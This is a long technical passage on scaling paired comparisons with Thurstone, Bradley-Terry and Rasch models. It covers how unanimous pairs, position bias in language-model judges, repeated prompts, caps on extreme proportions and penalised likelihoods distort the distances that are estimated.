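Position usually determines the choice when the gap between the scores is smaller than b, while the better item usually wins in both orders when the gap is larger. A large b therefore reproduces the car example without assuming any strategy for expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders would also improve predictions under this model, because it cancels much of the bias whatever its cause.

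A better test of whether order effects reflect indifference would be to offer a neutral answer and see whether the effects disappear. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depends. When asked directly about their preferences, the models chose one of these answers 48 to 100 percent of the time, so a forced choice clearly hides a lot of neutrality. But "it depends" is not the same as indifference, and indifference can explain the order effects only if the neutral answers fall on the pairs that show them. JEV could declare a tie and still reversed 8.8 percent of its other choices, which is evidence against indifference as the explanation for that model.

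A fixed bias is also too simple, because JEV's lean depended on the question. It leaned slightly towards the second answer when asked which one showed more knowledge, but had almost no lean when asked which expressed more uncertainty. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) treats reversals as errors and assumes that they are equally likely for every pair. JEV's reversals don't fit that assumption, because they were common in close pairs and absent in clear ones. The safest reading of "always A" is that the two items are close compared with the effect of position, but not necessarily equal.

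The difference affects distances. The next table uses the formula of Cai and colleagues with b = 3 to show the gap we calculate from the proportion pooled across the two orders.

| True gap in log-odds | Item 1 wins when first | Item 1 wins when second | Pooled proportion | Gap from pooled proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 98% | 12% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 99% | 27% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
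| 4 | 99.9% | 73% | 0.87 | 1.86 |

Pooling gives finite numbers but distorts the scale. The true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 come out in the ratio 1 to 2.6 to 9, and changing the unit can't correct that. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate b together with the scores instead of averaging it out, but they point out that a finite estimate may still not exist. In the car example, every answer within each order is the same, so the fit would keep improving as the gaps and b grew together without limit.

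### What another answer is worth

Ten answers to the same prompt can be treated as ten independent draws when measuring how random the model's choice is under that prompt. (If the model reports its token probabilities, one call may be enough.) But researchers usually want to know about the items, and the choice may also depend on the prompt's wording, order and labels. Repeating the same prompt does not measure their influence. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* examines randomness and wording separately. It repeats identical film pairs and also compares rankings from four wordings, with 4,000 comparisons for each.

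A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much repetition is worth when the aim is to generalise beyond the wordings used. Suppose we use m wordings and draw k answers for each. Let ρ be the correlation between two answers to the same wording, which is 0 if the wording makes no difference and 1 if it settles the answer completely. Then

effective sample size = m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

This is the number of independent answers, each to a fresh wording, that would estimate the overall choice proportion equally well. With 8 wordings, 10 answers each and a correlation of 0.9, it is 80 / 9.1, or about 9. At that correlation, if a pair's overall proportion is 0.5, two answers to the same wording would agree 95 percent of the time, while two answers to different wordings would agree only half the time.

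The table shows how the value of 80 answers depends on the way we collect them.

| Design | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 80 answers | 80 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 8 wordings, 10 answers each | 80 | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| 20 wordings, 4 answers each | 80 | 32 | 21.6 |
| 80 wordings, 1 answer each | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Repeating the same wordings more often hardly helps when the correlation is high. With 8 wordings and a correlation of 0.9, even a million answers to each would be worth fewer than nine independent answers. By this formula, new wordings are always at least as good as repeats, if they ask the same question and take no extra effort to write. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) cites earlier work on how to divide a budget between new prompts and repeats.

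The correction also weakens what we can conclude from a unanimous pair. If 80 independent answers all favor the same item, the two items are at least 1.79 apart under Case V, with 95 percent confidence. If the 80 answers are equivalent to only nine independent ones, the minimum falls to about 0.6. A pair with 80 identical answers gives no information about ρ, because the answers don't vary within or between wordings. We would have to estimate ρ from less one-sided pairs and assume the same value applies to the unanimous one.

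Varying the prompt may not produce much disagreement. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions in seven languages, with different phrasings, labels and punctuation, and the fitted positions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated. Choices in close pairs could still reverse without much effect on a correlation across hundreds of items, but the result suggests that many clear choices would stay unanimous under any reasonable wording.

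Panels of people rarely have this problem. Cattelan notes that outcomes are independent if a different person makes each comparison, but several choices by the same person may be related. When Viennese students compared universities, the most lopsided split was 250 to 34, for London against Stockholm, with 19 undecided. Two human judgments of the same pair of survey answers on interest rates matched 75 percent of the time.

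A person asked the same question twice may also change their answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days, and they preferred the same reply in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 percent when they had originally called one reply much better and 59 percent when they had called it only slightly better. Thurstone's method needs this pattern, in which answers change more often for closer pairs.

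Ten samples from one model are therefore no substitute for ten people. Ten different models would be closer to a panel, because models often disagree with one another. Huang and colleagues gave the same 20 traveller profiles to two sizes of Llama, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and the models agreed on the most likely destination for only 30 percent of the profiles. But a scale built from such disagreements would describe a population of models, as Thurstone's scale of crimes described a population of students. It would not show how far apart the items are for any one model.

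## What happens if extreme proportions are left out or capped?

The traditional remedy is to leave extreme proportions out. In *Psychometric Methods* (1954), J. P. Guilford advised against using any above 0.977 or below 0.023. In *Techniques of Attitude Scale Construction* (1957), A. L. Edwards set the limits at 0.98 and 0.02, but thought that 0.99 and 0.01 might be usable with 200 or more judges. The upper limits correspond to z-scores of 2.00, 2.05 and 2.33.

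These limits make sense as a guard against sampling error. With 100 judges, the standard error of a z-score is about 0.13 for an evenly split pair and 0.29 for a proportion of 0.98. With 200 judges, it is about 0.26 for a proportion of 0.99, so the standard error is similar at both of Edwards' limits. But 200 answers from one language model to one prompt can't be treated as 200 judges if the aim is to generalise beyond that prompt.

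With fewer than 44 comparisons per pair, all these limits remove only the unanimous pairs, because a single loss brings the proportion below 0.977.

### Scaling a table with gaps

Once we leave a cell out, we can no longer use Thurstone's column averages. Suppose D beats A every time in the original four-item example, and we drop that pair but keep the other five z-scores. This removes the lowest z-score from A's column and the highest from D's. The averages of the remaining cells are −0.5, −0.375, 0.125 and 0.833, which puts the items at 0, 0.13, 0.63 and 1.33 instead of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.

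Least squares avoids this error by fitting only the differences that remain. The version in Kaiser and Serlin, in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1978), which they credit to Harold Gulliksen, is easy to work through by hand. Let x be an item's position, k the number of other items it still has a z-score against, and d the sum of those z-scores. Minimizing the squared error gives one equation per item:

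k × x − (sum of the positions of those k items) = d

These equations fix only the differences between positions, so we also require all the positions to add up to zero. Adding that condition to each equation gives

(k + 1) × x + (sum of the positions of the items it has no z-score against) = d

For the four items without the D–A cell, the equations are

3A + D = −0.5 − 1 = −1.5

4B = 0.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.5

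4C = 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5

A + 3D = 1.5 + 1 = 2.5

The solution is A = −0.875, B = −0.375, C = 0.125 and D = 1.125. Measured from A, the positions are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, which are correct. The missing comparison caused no error because D was still linked to A through B and C.

Kaiser and Serlin prove that a solution exists if and only if the remaining pairs link every item to every other, at least indirectly. This requires at least n − 1 pairs for n items. With exactly n − 1, the fit is always perfect because there are no extra pairs to test it against. Their example rates 12 American college football teams from 24 of the 66 possible games. They point out that adding a thirteenth team that had played only one of the others would raise their measure of fit, even though the new team's rating would not be stable.

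In every pair that isn't unanimous, each item wins at least once. If these pairs link all the items, the data satisfy strong connectivity, the condition for a finite maximum likelihood estimate. So leaving out the unanimous pairs never produces a complete scale from data that have no finite maximum likelihood estimate.

### A crime scale with 16 unanimous pairs

Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, shows the effect of this remedy on real data. She asked students and army personnel in New Zealand to compare ten crimes, and analysed the answers of 77 people. All 77 agreed on 16 of the 45 pairs.

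Trynes used Edwards' method for incomplete tables, which finds the distance between neighbouring crimes in the ranking by subtracting one column of z-scores from the other. It averages these differences over the rows where both columns have an entry, then adds up the distances from the bottom of the scale. Murder was chosen unanimously over eight of the other nine crimes, so its distance from rape, 1.34, depends on a single proportion, the 91 percent who thought murder was worse.

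The method failed for two subgroups. Among female students, the columns for theft and burglary had no row in common, so Trynes could not place burglary or any of the six crimes above it on the scale. Among male army personnel, she could not place murder.

Even a couple of answers in the remaining cells can shift the scale, as two crimes at its lower end show. In the direct comparison, 79 percent thought receiving stolen goods worse than possessing cannabis, which gives a distance of 0.81. The final scale puts them only 0.23 apart. One reason is that 74 of 77 people judged burglary worse than possessing cannabis, and 76 of 77 judged it worse than receiving. At such extreme proportions, those two extra answers make a difference of 0.46, which counts as evidence that receiving is the less serious offence. Trynes had dropped only unanimous cells. Edwards' limit of 0.98 would also have removed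 the cell with 76 out of 77, and the distance between the two crimes would have risen to 0.40.

Trynes was surprised that earlier crime studies had no such gaps. In one from 1967, about 2 percent of the subjects rated murder as less serious than receiving stolen goods. Following another researcher, she treats those ratings as mistakes. She had told her own subjects to be consistent and excluded one who was not. So the earlier scales may have been complete only because some people answered carelessly.

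### Luck decides which pairs remain

Researchers can leave pairs out of the design, even non-randomly, provided the model fits. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, a chapter on comparing examination standards, explains that the estimated distance between two exam scripts then does not depend on which other scripts they are compared with. But dropping pairs based on their results is a problem, because the pairs that remain are the ones in which the weaker item did unusually well.

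The next table shows the effect for 20 comparisons per pair, when we drop a pair only if it is unanimous.

| True distance | Chance that the pair is kept | Average z-score if kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.40 |
| 2 | 37% | 1.56 |
| 2.5 | 12% | 1.62 |
| 3 | 3% | 1.64 |

No pair we keep can have a z-score above 1.64, so pairs with true distances of 2 and 3 get almost the same z-scores when we keep them.

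For the more consistent judge in the four-item example, even the closest pairs have true proportions beyond all the limits of Guilford and Edwards. With enough comparisons to measure the proportions accurately, we would drop all six cells and have no scale. With 20 comparisons, a lucky win by the weaker item might let us keep one of the closer pairs, but we would almost certainly still drop every cell that links D to the other items.

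A larger set does better if it contains close neighbours. For example, eight items at 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 form 28 pairs, of which 21 are at least 3 apart and will nearly always be left out with 20 comparisons per pair. The scale then depends on the seven pairs of neighbours, and each of the three pairs with a gap of 2 has only a 37 percent chance of being kept. All eight items stay linked in about 6 percent of data sets. Even then, the gaps of 1 and 2 are estimated at about 1.03 and 1.56 on average, so the longer gap looks 1.5 times as long as the shorter one instead of twice as long.

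Increasing the number of comparisons to 1,000 per pair and using Edwards' wider limit of 0.99 would almost always keep all seven neighbouring pairs, with little bias. The remedy can therefore work for a consistent judge if the items in every neighbouring pair are close enough that the judge regularly chooses the lower-ranked one.

### Replacing infinity with a number

Tsukida and Gupta consider leaving cells out "too heavy-handed", because a unanimous result is strong evidence that one item ranks higher. An analyst can instead keep the cell and give it a finite value, either by capping every proportion at a fixed limit such as 0.98 or by altering the counts. One common correction moves half a win from the winner to the loser, which turns 20–0 into 19.5–0.5. Another adds one win to each side, making it 21–1. Tsukida and Gupta recommend half a count but say that no value is best in general.

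The `thurstone` function in psych, a package for the statistical language R, can take a set of rankings as input. When it does, it limits all proportions to between 1/(4N) and 1 − 1/(4N), where N is the number of people who ranked the items (*R/thurstone.R*, 2005). The table gives the z-score that each rule assigns to a unanimous pair.

| Comparisons, all won by one item | Half a win moved | One win added to each side | Limit in psych |
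|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.38 | 1.96 |
| 20 | 1.96 | 1.69 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 2.58 | 2.33 | 2.81 |
| 1,000 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 3.48 |

If a judge always chooses the same item in a pair, the estimated distance between the two items depends only on the capping rule and the number of times we ask, and it grows with that number.

### Why a capped scale is evenly spaced

Suppose a judge ranks n items in a complete order and every pair is unanimous. Give every win the z-score c and every loss −c. The item ranked r from the bottom has beaten the r − 1 items below it and lost to the n − r items above it. Its column therefore contains r − 1 entries of +c, n − r entries of −c, and a zero for the item against itself. The column average is

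[c(r − 1) − c(n − r)] / n = c(2r − n − 1) / n

Moving up one rank increases r by 1 and the average by 2c/n. This step is the same size everywhere on the scale, so the result is the rank order with equal spacing, multiplied by a constant the analyst chose.

With four items and a cap of 0.98, c is 2.05 and the step is 1.03. With a cap of 0.999, c is 3.09 and the step is 1.55. Under both caps, the estimated gap between C and D equals the one between A and B, although the true gap between C and D is twice as long.

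The step between neighbours also depends on the number of items. With 100 items and a cap of 0.98, neighbours are only 0.04 apart, so Case V would predict a 52 percent majority for a pair on which the judge always made the same choice. Comparing predicted and observed proportions, as Thurstone did, would expose this error. With four items, the predicted majority for neighbours is 85 percent, which is closer but still too low.

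Replacing the normal curve makes no difference, because the proof uses only the fact that every win counts the same. Kaiser and Serlin score each football game as +1 or −1, which amounts to a cap of 1. Averaging the proportions themselves, which are never infinite, gives a Borda score. For a complete unanimous order, this equals (r − 1)/(n − 1), so the scores are again evenly spaced. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, use Borda scores to compare language models on several abilities and find those that no other model beats on every ability. This requires only the order of the models, which they prove Borda scores preserve.

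Uneven spacing on a capped scale may still be an artefact of how often each pair was compared. Suppose all six pairs of A, B, C and D are unanimous, but we compared C with D 1,000 times and every other pair 20 times. Moving half a win to the losing item in each pair gives the C–D pair a z-score of 3.29 and the others 1.96. The gaps between neighbours are then 0.98, 0.65 and 1.64, so D seems far from the rest only because we compared it with C more often. Studies that choose new pairs based on earlier results can easily end up with uneven counts.

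A single stray answer has a similar effect. If every pair was compared 20 times and A won once against B, moving half a win to the loser in each of the five unanimous pairs gives gaps of 0.82, 1.06 and 0.98. The first two true gaps are equal, and the third is twice as long as either.

### When the remedies work

Both remedies are reasonable when unanimous pairs are rare. The next table shows the results of each remedy for two judges, with 20 comparisons per pair. The noisy judge gives the results used earlier, in which only D against A is unanimous. For the consistent judge, all six pairs are unanimous. The table lists the positions of A, B, C and D, with A at zero.

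| Remedy | Noisy judge (truth: 0, 0.5, 1, 2) | Consistent judge (truth: 0, 2.5, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the unanimous pairs | 0, 0.51, 1.05, 2.12 | No scale |
| Move half a win | 0, 0.47, 1.01, 2.04 | 0, 0.98, 1.96, 2.94 |
| Cap at 0.98 | 0, 0.49, 1.03, 2.09 | 0, 1.03, 2.05, 3.08 |
| Cap at 0.999 | 0, 0.75, 1.29, 2.61 | 0, 1.55, 3.09, 4.64 |

For the noisy judge, the first three remedies nearly agree, because five measured distances determine most of the scale. The cap of 0.999 does worse because it treats 20 wins out of 20 as a distance of 3.09, which pushes A and D away from the two items between them. It is therefore useful to run the analysis with two or three different caps. If the ratios between distances barely change, that suggests the cap has little influence on the scale. But this test isn't enough to validate a scale, because the consistent judge's ratios don't change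 at all.

The choice of remedy also matters more when items are farther apart. Tsukida and Gupta simulated 25 judgments on each pair of ten items and found that the least-squares methods, including both remedies, became less accurate as the true positions spread out.

If only the order matters, capping is harmless for a complete unanimous order because it returns that order. Leaving out the extreme proportions is worse for this purpose because it discards the clearest evidence about which item ranks higher.

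### What common software does

A program may return finite values only because it applied a cap, and whether it does so may depend on the form of the input. Given 20 identical rankings of four items, psych's `thurstone` function applies its cap and returns 0, 1.12, 2.24 and 3.36. Given the same data as a table of proportions, it applies no cap (*R/thurstone.R*) and returns "not a number" for all four positions. For a table in which only D against A is unanimous, it returns "not a number" for A and infinity for the other three.

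In the Matlab code that Tsukida and Gupta print, the function for complete tables has no protection against infinite z-scores. The function for incomplete tables marks every cell with a z-score beyond 2 as missing but still adds it into the row totals, so an infinite z-score ruins the result and a large finite one distorts it without warning. If D beats A 98 percent of the time in the original example, and the other z-scores are exact, this function returns 0, 1.53, 2.03 and 4.05 instead of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Setting the marked cells to zero before adding up the rows corrects this.

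According to Bramley, most programs for the Rasch model, the logistic counterpart of Case V, remove any script that wins or loses all its comparisons, fit the rest, and then extrapolate a value for the removed script. This fails when the order is complete and unanimous. Removing D and A leaves only B and C, and C has always beaten B, so they have to be removed too, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

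## Do Rasch-type estimates and penalties solve the problem?

Most programs for Rasch's model give every item a finite score, even one that won all its comparisons. They do this by adding an assumption, which is not part of the model, about how far an unbeaten item is likely to lie from the rest. When nearly every pair is unanimous, that assumption determines most of the distances.

### From test answers to paired comparisons

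The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised his model for intelligence and attainment tests. A person of ability t answers a question of difficulty a correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t − a))

Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, showed how this leads to the logistic version of Case V. Suppose a person answers two questions, with difficulties a₁ and a₂, and gets exactly one right. We can divide the probability of getting only the first right by the probability of getting only the second right. Everything cancels except

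e^(t − a₁) / e^(t − a₂) = e^(a₂ − a₁)

The person's ability has disappeared. Given that exactly one answer is right, the probability that it is the first is therefore 1 / (1 + e^−(a₂ − a₁)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with easiness in place of strength. (If both answers are right, or both wrong, they don't show which question is harder.)

In a paired comparison, the judge's effect cancels out even sooner. Thurstone remarked that a judge in a generous mood sees a little more merit in both of two handwriting specimens. Andrich points out that the mood adds the same amount to both impressions, so it cancels when the judge compares them.

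For paired comparisons, Rasch-type estimation maximizes the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so it still has a finite solution only under Ford's condition of strong connectivity.

### An unbeaten item still has no finite score

Ability tests have the same problem. Linacre (2013) explains in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* that the Rasch estimate for a person who answers every question correctly is infinite. He also describes a more extreme case, the Guttman pattern, in which everyone answers all questions correctly up to some difficulty and fails all the harder ones. These answers put the people in a perfect order, but we can't tell from them whether the best two are further apart than the worst two. We need some disorder to measure distances, such as an able person failing an easy question. Paired comparisons that produce a complete unanimous order lack this disorder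 too.

The gap can be hard to spot. Linacre had often analysed a set of Olympic figure skating marks in which nine judges scored 80 performances. The top five received only 58s and 59s, and no other performance received more than 58, so the marks didn't determine the distance between the fifth and sixth performances. The program needed more than 700 passes through the data instead of the usual 20 or so, but it took Linacre ten years to notice why.

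Manuals and notes for specialist software cover the problem. Linacre's *Extreme scores*, a page of the manual for his program Winsteps, explains that the program reports the measures as inestimable if removing the extreme scores leaves nothing to fit. ACER's *Conquest Notes 2 PairWiseComparisons* explains that objects with perfect or zero scores normally have no finite estimate, but that ConQuest users can replace the zero with a small value.

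General statistical software may not warn users that an estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the first 262 games of an American basketball season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The standard regression function in R estimated the 76ers' ability at −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97. The correct estimate was minus infinity, with an infinite standard error. Anyone who took the reported numbers literally would have found no significant difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games.

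### Adjusting the score of an unbeaten item

One remedy treats a perfect score as slightly less than perfect. Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, justifies this by noting that scores are whole numbers. Someone with an expected score of 9.7 on a ten-question test will usually score 10, so we can take a 10 to mean the lowest ability that would normally produce it.

Linacre (1998), in *Paired Comparison*, applies this to sports teams. He treats an unbeaten team with W wins as if it had W − 0.33 wins and 0.33 losses. Its ability B is then approximately

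B = M + X × ln( (W − 0.33) / 0.33 )

where M is the average ability of its opponents and X is a factor that depends on how widely they are spread. If all the opponents are equally strong, X is 1, and a team with 20 wins lies 4.09 above them in log-odds. A team with 19 wins and one loss lies 2.94 above them.

Linacre saw a flaw in this approach, which always places the unbeaten team about one unit above the team with a single loss, however many games they play. The two teams should come closer together as the number of games grows, since a single loss in a thousand games is weak evidence of a difference between them.

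Wright lists eight ways to place extreme scores and considers most of the differences between them "hair-splitting". All eight assume that nobody would give a test to a person for whom it was irrelevant, so a perfect score probably lies only just beyond the range of the test. As a rule of thumb, he puts it at least one unit beyond the next-highest score and demands a convincing justification for more than 1.2 units.

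That assumption is sensible for an examination. It is much weaker for the events that Mazeika and colleagues listed, because they did not choose events such as the kayak and the asteroid for being close in value.

### Linacre's basketball test

Another approach is to add imaginary results to the data. Linacre considers two versions. In central imputation, every team gets one win and one loss against an imaginary team of average ability, and his test gave each of these games half the weight of a real one. In extreme imputation, every team gets a loss against an imaginary team 5 log-odds units above the average and a win against one 5 units below it.

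Linacre tested these methods on 87 American college basketball teams. By 30 November 1998, they had played 124 games against one another. Thirty-five of the teams had only wins or only losses and needed an invented element to get a finite score. By 22 December, the teams had played 203 games and every team had both won and lost, so he could estimate all the scores without adjustment. He then compared the November scores from each method with the December ones.

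| Method used in November | Correlation with December scores | Spread of the November scores |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme scores adjusted by 0.3 | 0.59 | Much too wide |
| Extreme scores adjusted by 0.5 | 0.56 | Slightly narrower, but still too wide |
| Central imputation | 0.67 | Too narrow |
| Extreme imputation | 0.71 | Slightly too wide |

Extreme imputation worked best, but Linacre had chosen the distance of 5 units after pilot analyses of college football, so it already reflected how far apart college teams tend to be. The December scores also included the November games, which helps every method.

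The more serious difficulty for language models is that Linacre could run the test only because the unbeaten teams eventually lost and the winless ones eventually won. He describes the invented results as expressing a conviction that any team can sometimes win and sometimes lose, and by December these teams had done both. A model that always picks the same item may never give the contrary answers needed to show which adjustment was best, even if it is asked more questions.

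### Penalties and what they assume

Statisticians more often add a penalty to the log-likelihood. Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, use the ridge penalty, which maximizes

log-likelihood − (λ/2) × (sum of the squared scores)

An infinite score would now incur an infinite penalty. The number λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls all the scores towards zero. The resulting scores are the most probable ones given the observed choices, under a normal prior on each score with mean 0 and variance 1/λ.

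Another penalty comes from David Firth's work on bias reduction. For the logistic model, one adds

½ × ln |I|

where |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the comparisons would pin down the scores. For a single pair with n comparisons and winning probability p, it is simply n × p × (1 − p). The logarithm of this falls to minus infinity as p approaches 1, which keeps the scores finite. Apart from a constant, the penalty is ½ ln p + ½ ln (1 − p), so for one pair it amounts to giving each item an extra half win. Kosmidis and Firth prove that this type of penalty always gives finite estimates, provided the design could determine the scores at all, and that the proof also covers the normal curve of Case V.

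Glickman proposes two penalties in the form of invented results. The first adds δ wins for each side to every pair of items, where δ can be a fraction. He calls these pseudo-games. They add the following term to the log-likelihood, summed over all pairs:

δ × ln( p × (1 − p) )

To choose δ, he suggests asking how likely one item is to beat another again if all we know is that it won their only comparison. If the answer is q, then

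q = (1 + δ) / (1 + 2δ), so δ = (1 − q) / (2q − 1)

An analyst who thinks that one win should imply a 75 percent chance of another would set δ to 0.5. One who thinks the chance should be 99 percent would set it to 1/98.

Glickman's second construction adds a phantom player, an imaginary opponent with a fixed score of 0, and gives every item ρ wins and ρ losses against it. This pulls each score directly towards 0 and also fixes the zero point. Close to zero, both constructions behave like a ridge penalty, but for large scores the phantom player's penalty grows in proportion to the score instead of its square, so it shrinks outliers less than a ridge penalty does.

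The number q is easy to interpret but has a large effect on a unanimous pair. If an item has won n comparisons out of n, pseudo-games put the gap at

ln( (n + δ) / δ )

The next table gives this gap for 20 wins out of 20 and, for comparison, the gap for 19 wins and one loss.

| Chance of another win after a single win (q) | δ | Gap after 20–0 | Gap after 19–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1 | 3.04 | 2.30 |
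| 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.71 | 2.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.125 | 5.08 | 2.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 7.58 | 2.93 |

Across all four settings, the gap stays between 2.3 and 2.9 when there is one loss, but ranges from 3.0 to 7.6 when there is none. With no losses, the analyst's choice of setting affects the gap more than the judge's 20 wins do.

As with caps, a single stray answer can give two pairs with the same true distance very different estimates. At q = 0.99, one loss reduces the estimated distance from 7.58 to 2.93.

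### The gap grows with the number of questions

As with the corrections to extreme counts, the gap grows when we ask more often. With δ = 0.5, a unanimous pair has a gap of 3.0 after 10 comparisons, 5.3 after 100 and 7.6 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

Some growth in the estimated gap is reasonable, since 1,000 identical answers rule out more small gaps than 10 do. If the model can give the rarer answer, it eventually will, and the estimate will then settle near the true gap. But if a model always gives its most probable answer, the estimate keeps growing for as long as the researcher keeps asking, so its size depends partly on the researcher's budget.

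The right value of n may also be unclear, because 80 answers spread over eight wordings of a question can carry as little information as nine independent ones. With δ = 0.5, the gap is 5.1 if n is 80 and 2.9 if n is 9.

Confidence intervals don't solve this. Kosmidis and Firth point out that a penalised estimate can take only a limited set of values, so the usual intervals always miss the true scores when those are large enough. With 20 comparisons of one pair, the largest gap that Firth's penalty can produce is 3.71, with a standard error of 1.47, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.8 to 6.6. If the true gap is 10, the interval misses it whatever the judge answers.

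### Every unanimous order gets the same scores

More items don't supply the missing distances. In the Bradley-Terry model, each win of item 1 over item 2 adds u₁ − ln(e^u₁ + e^u₂) to the log-likelihood. If we compare every pair m times, the total is

(sum over items of wins × score) − m × (sum over pairs of ln(e^u₁ + e^u₂))

The results affect the estimates only through each item's total number of wins. D and C tied in the earlier cycle because each had won 40 comparisons. This remains true with a penalty that depends only on the scores.

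In a unanimous order, the lowest item has no wins, the next has m, the next 2m, and so on. All unanimous orders of the same number of items therefore get the same scores, whatever the true distances. The choices are also identical, so neither Case V nor any other method can recover different distances from them without other information.

For the consistent judge, whose four items lie at 0, 2.5, 5 and 10, the penalties give these positions in log-odds units when all six pairs are unanimous.

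| Penalty | 20 comparisons per pair | 200 comparisons per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0, 2.00, 3.79, 5.79 | 0, 3.64, 7.01, 10.64 |
| Pseudo-games, δ = 0.5 | 0, 2.67, 5.08, 7.75 | 0, 4.90, 9.52, 14.42 |
| Phantom player, ρ = 0.5 | 0, 3.72, 6.91, 10.63 | 0, 5.99, 11.36, 17.35 |
| Firth's penalty | 0, 3.71, 7.42, 11.13 | 0, 5.99, 11.99, 17.98 |

Item C's true position is halfway between A and D, but all four penalties put it about two-thirds of the way from A to D, with either number of comparisons. They space the items almost as evenly as a cap on extreme proportions does, although the ridge penalty and Glickman's two constructions make the middle gap slightly shorter than the outer ones.

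The four penalties agree closely on the relative distances here, but all of them are wrong. Glickman advises fitting several penalties and treating agreement between them as support for the conclusions, which is good advice when the answers contain some disagreement. The total length of the scale is a better warning sign here, since it varies by a factor of almost two between penalties fitted to the same 120 answers and grows by more than half when we ask ten times as often.

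The Winsteps manual also offers ways to scale data with a perfect Guttman pattern. In *No non-extreme persons/items*, Linacre suggests adding dummy records with some contrary answers, or fixing the two most extreme items "a conveniently long distance apart", for example 10 units. The analyst's choices determine the length of a scale made this way.

### Can the data choose the penalty?

Analysts usually choose λ, δ or ρ by cross-validation. They hide some of the comparisons, fit the rest with several strengths of penalty, and keep the strength that best predicts the hidden answers. When the order is unanimous, every hidden answer agrees with the fitted order, so larger gaps between scores always predict the answers better. Weaker penalties always give larger gaps, so cross-validation picks the weakest penalty tried. If one of the options is no penalty, cross-validation picks it and the scores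 become infinite again.

Hiding all the comparisons of a pair doesn't help either. If we hide every comparison between B and C, the two have identical records against A and D, so the model gives each a 50 percent chance of beating the other under any penalty. For pairs further apart in the ranking, the weakest penalty still predicts best. Glickman warns that highly separated data may contain too little information for cross-validation and suggests using expert judgment or a fully specified prior instead.

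Varin and Firth have a faster method that doesn't require repeated fitting, and it fails in the same way. They look at two comparisons that share an item, such as B against A and B against C. If B wins both or loses both, they count the two comparisons as concordant, and if B wins only one, as discordant. With c concordant and d discordant cases, they calculate

τ = (c − d) / (c + d)

λ = (1 − 2 sin(πτ/2)) / sin(πτ/2)

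In a unanimous order, the highest of any three items beats the other two, the lowest loses to both, and the middle one wins once and loses once. That makes two concordant cases for each discordant one, so τ is 1/3. The sine is then exactly ½ and λ is 0, so there is no penalty.

For small samples, Varin and Firth add two imaginary cases per item, one concordant and one discordant. With four items in a unanimous order, this gives a λ of 1.24 if we compare each pair once. If we compare each pair 20 times and count every repetition, λ falls to 0.003. The adjustment keeps the scores finite, but repeating the same answers removes almost all of its effect.

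The width of a prior also has to be chosen. Whelan (2017) evaluates priors by four criteria in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*. As Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, the prior should be a proper probability distribution, and it should not change if we swap two items, swap winning with losing, or remove an item. Some common priors don't meet all four criteria, including the Jeffreys prior behind Firth's penalty. Whelan finds that independent normal distributions do, as does a type of logistic distribution, which is the prior equivalent of Glickman's phantom player. The criteria don't determine the width of either prior, which is its only free parameter.

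A Bayesian analysis can at least show how uncertain a distance is. Suppose an item wins 20 comparisons out of 20, and our prior for the gap is a normal distribution centred on zero. The posterior median is 5.8 if the prior's standard deviation is 5, and 9.1 if it is 10. The 20 wins rule out most small gaps, but how large the gap could plausibly be depends on the prior, so a report should give results for several prior widths.

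One way to choose a penalty is to test how useful the resulting scores are for another task. In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to compare five of their own solutions to a problem. Each round used four comparisons, just enough to link all five solutions. Some ranking always fits so few answers perfectly, so the researchers added a ridge penalty. They tried several strengths and measured how well the scores helped identify unreliable reasoning. Performance fell when the penalty was stronger than λ = 1 but hardly changed when it was weaker.

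That result justifies their choice for checking how stable the models' rankings were. It doesn't justify any particular distance between two solutions, because penalties that produce a wide range of distances worked equally well.

### Where penalties work well

Penalties are useful when the judge sometimes gives different answers for the same pair. In the four-item example, the true positions are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. For the noisy judge, after rescaling so that D is at 2, pseudo-games with δ = 0.5 put the items at 0, 0.49, 0.99 and 2, and the ridge penalty with λ = 1 puts them at 0, 0.50, 1.00 and 2. As with caps, the pairs with mixed results determine most of the spacing.

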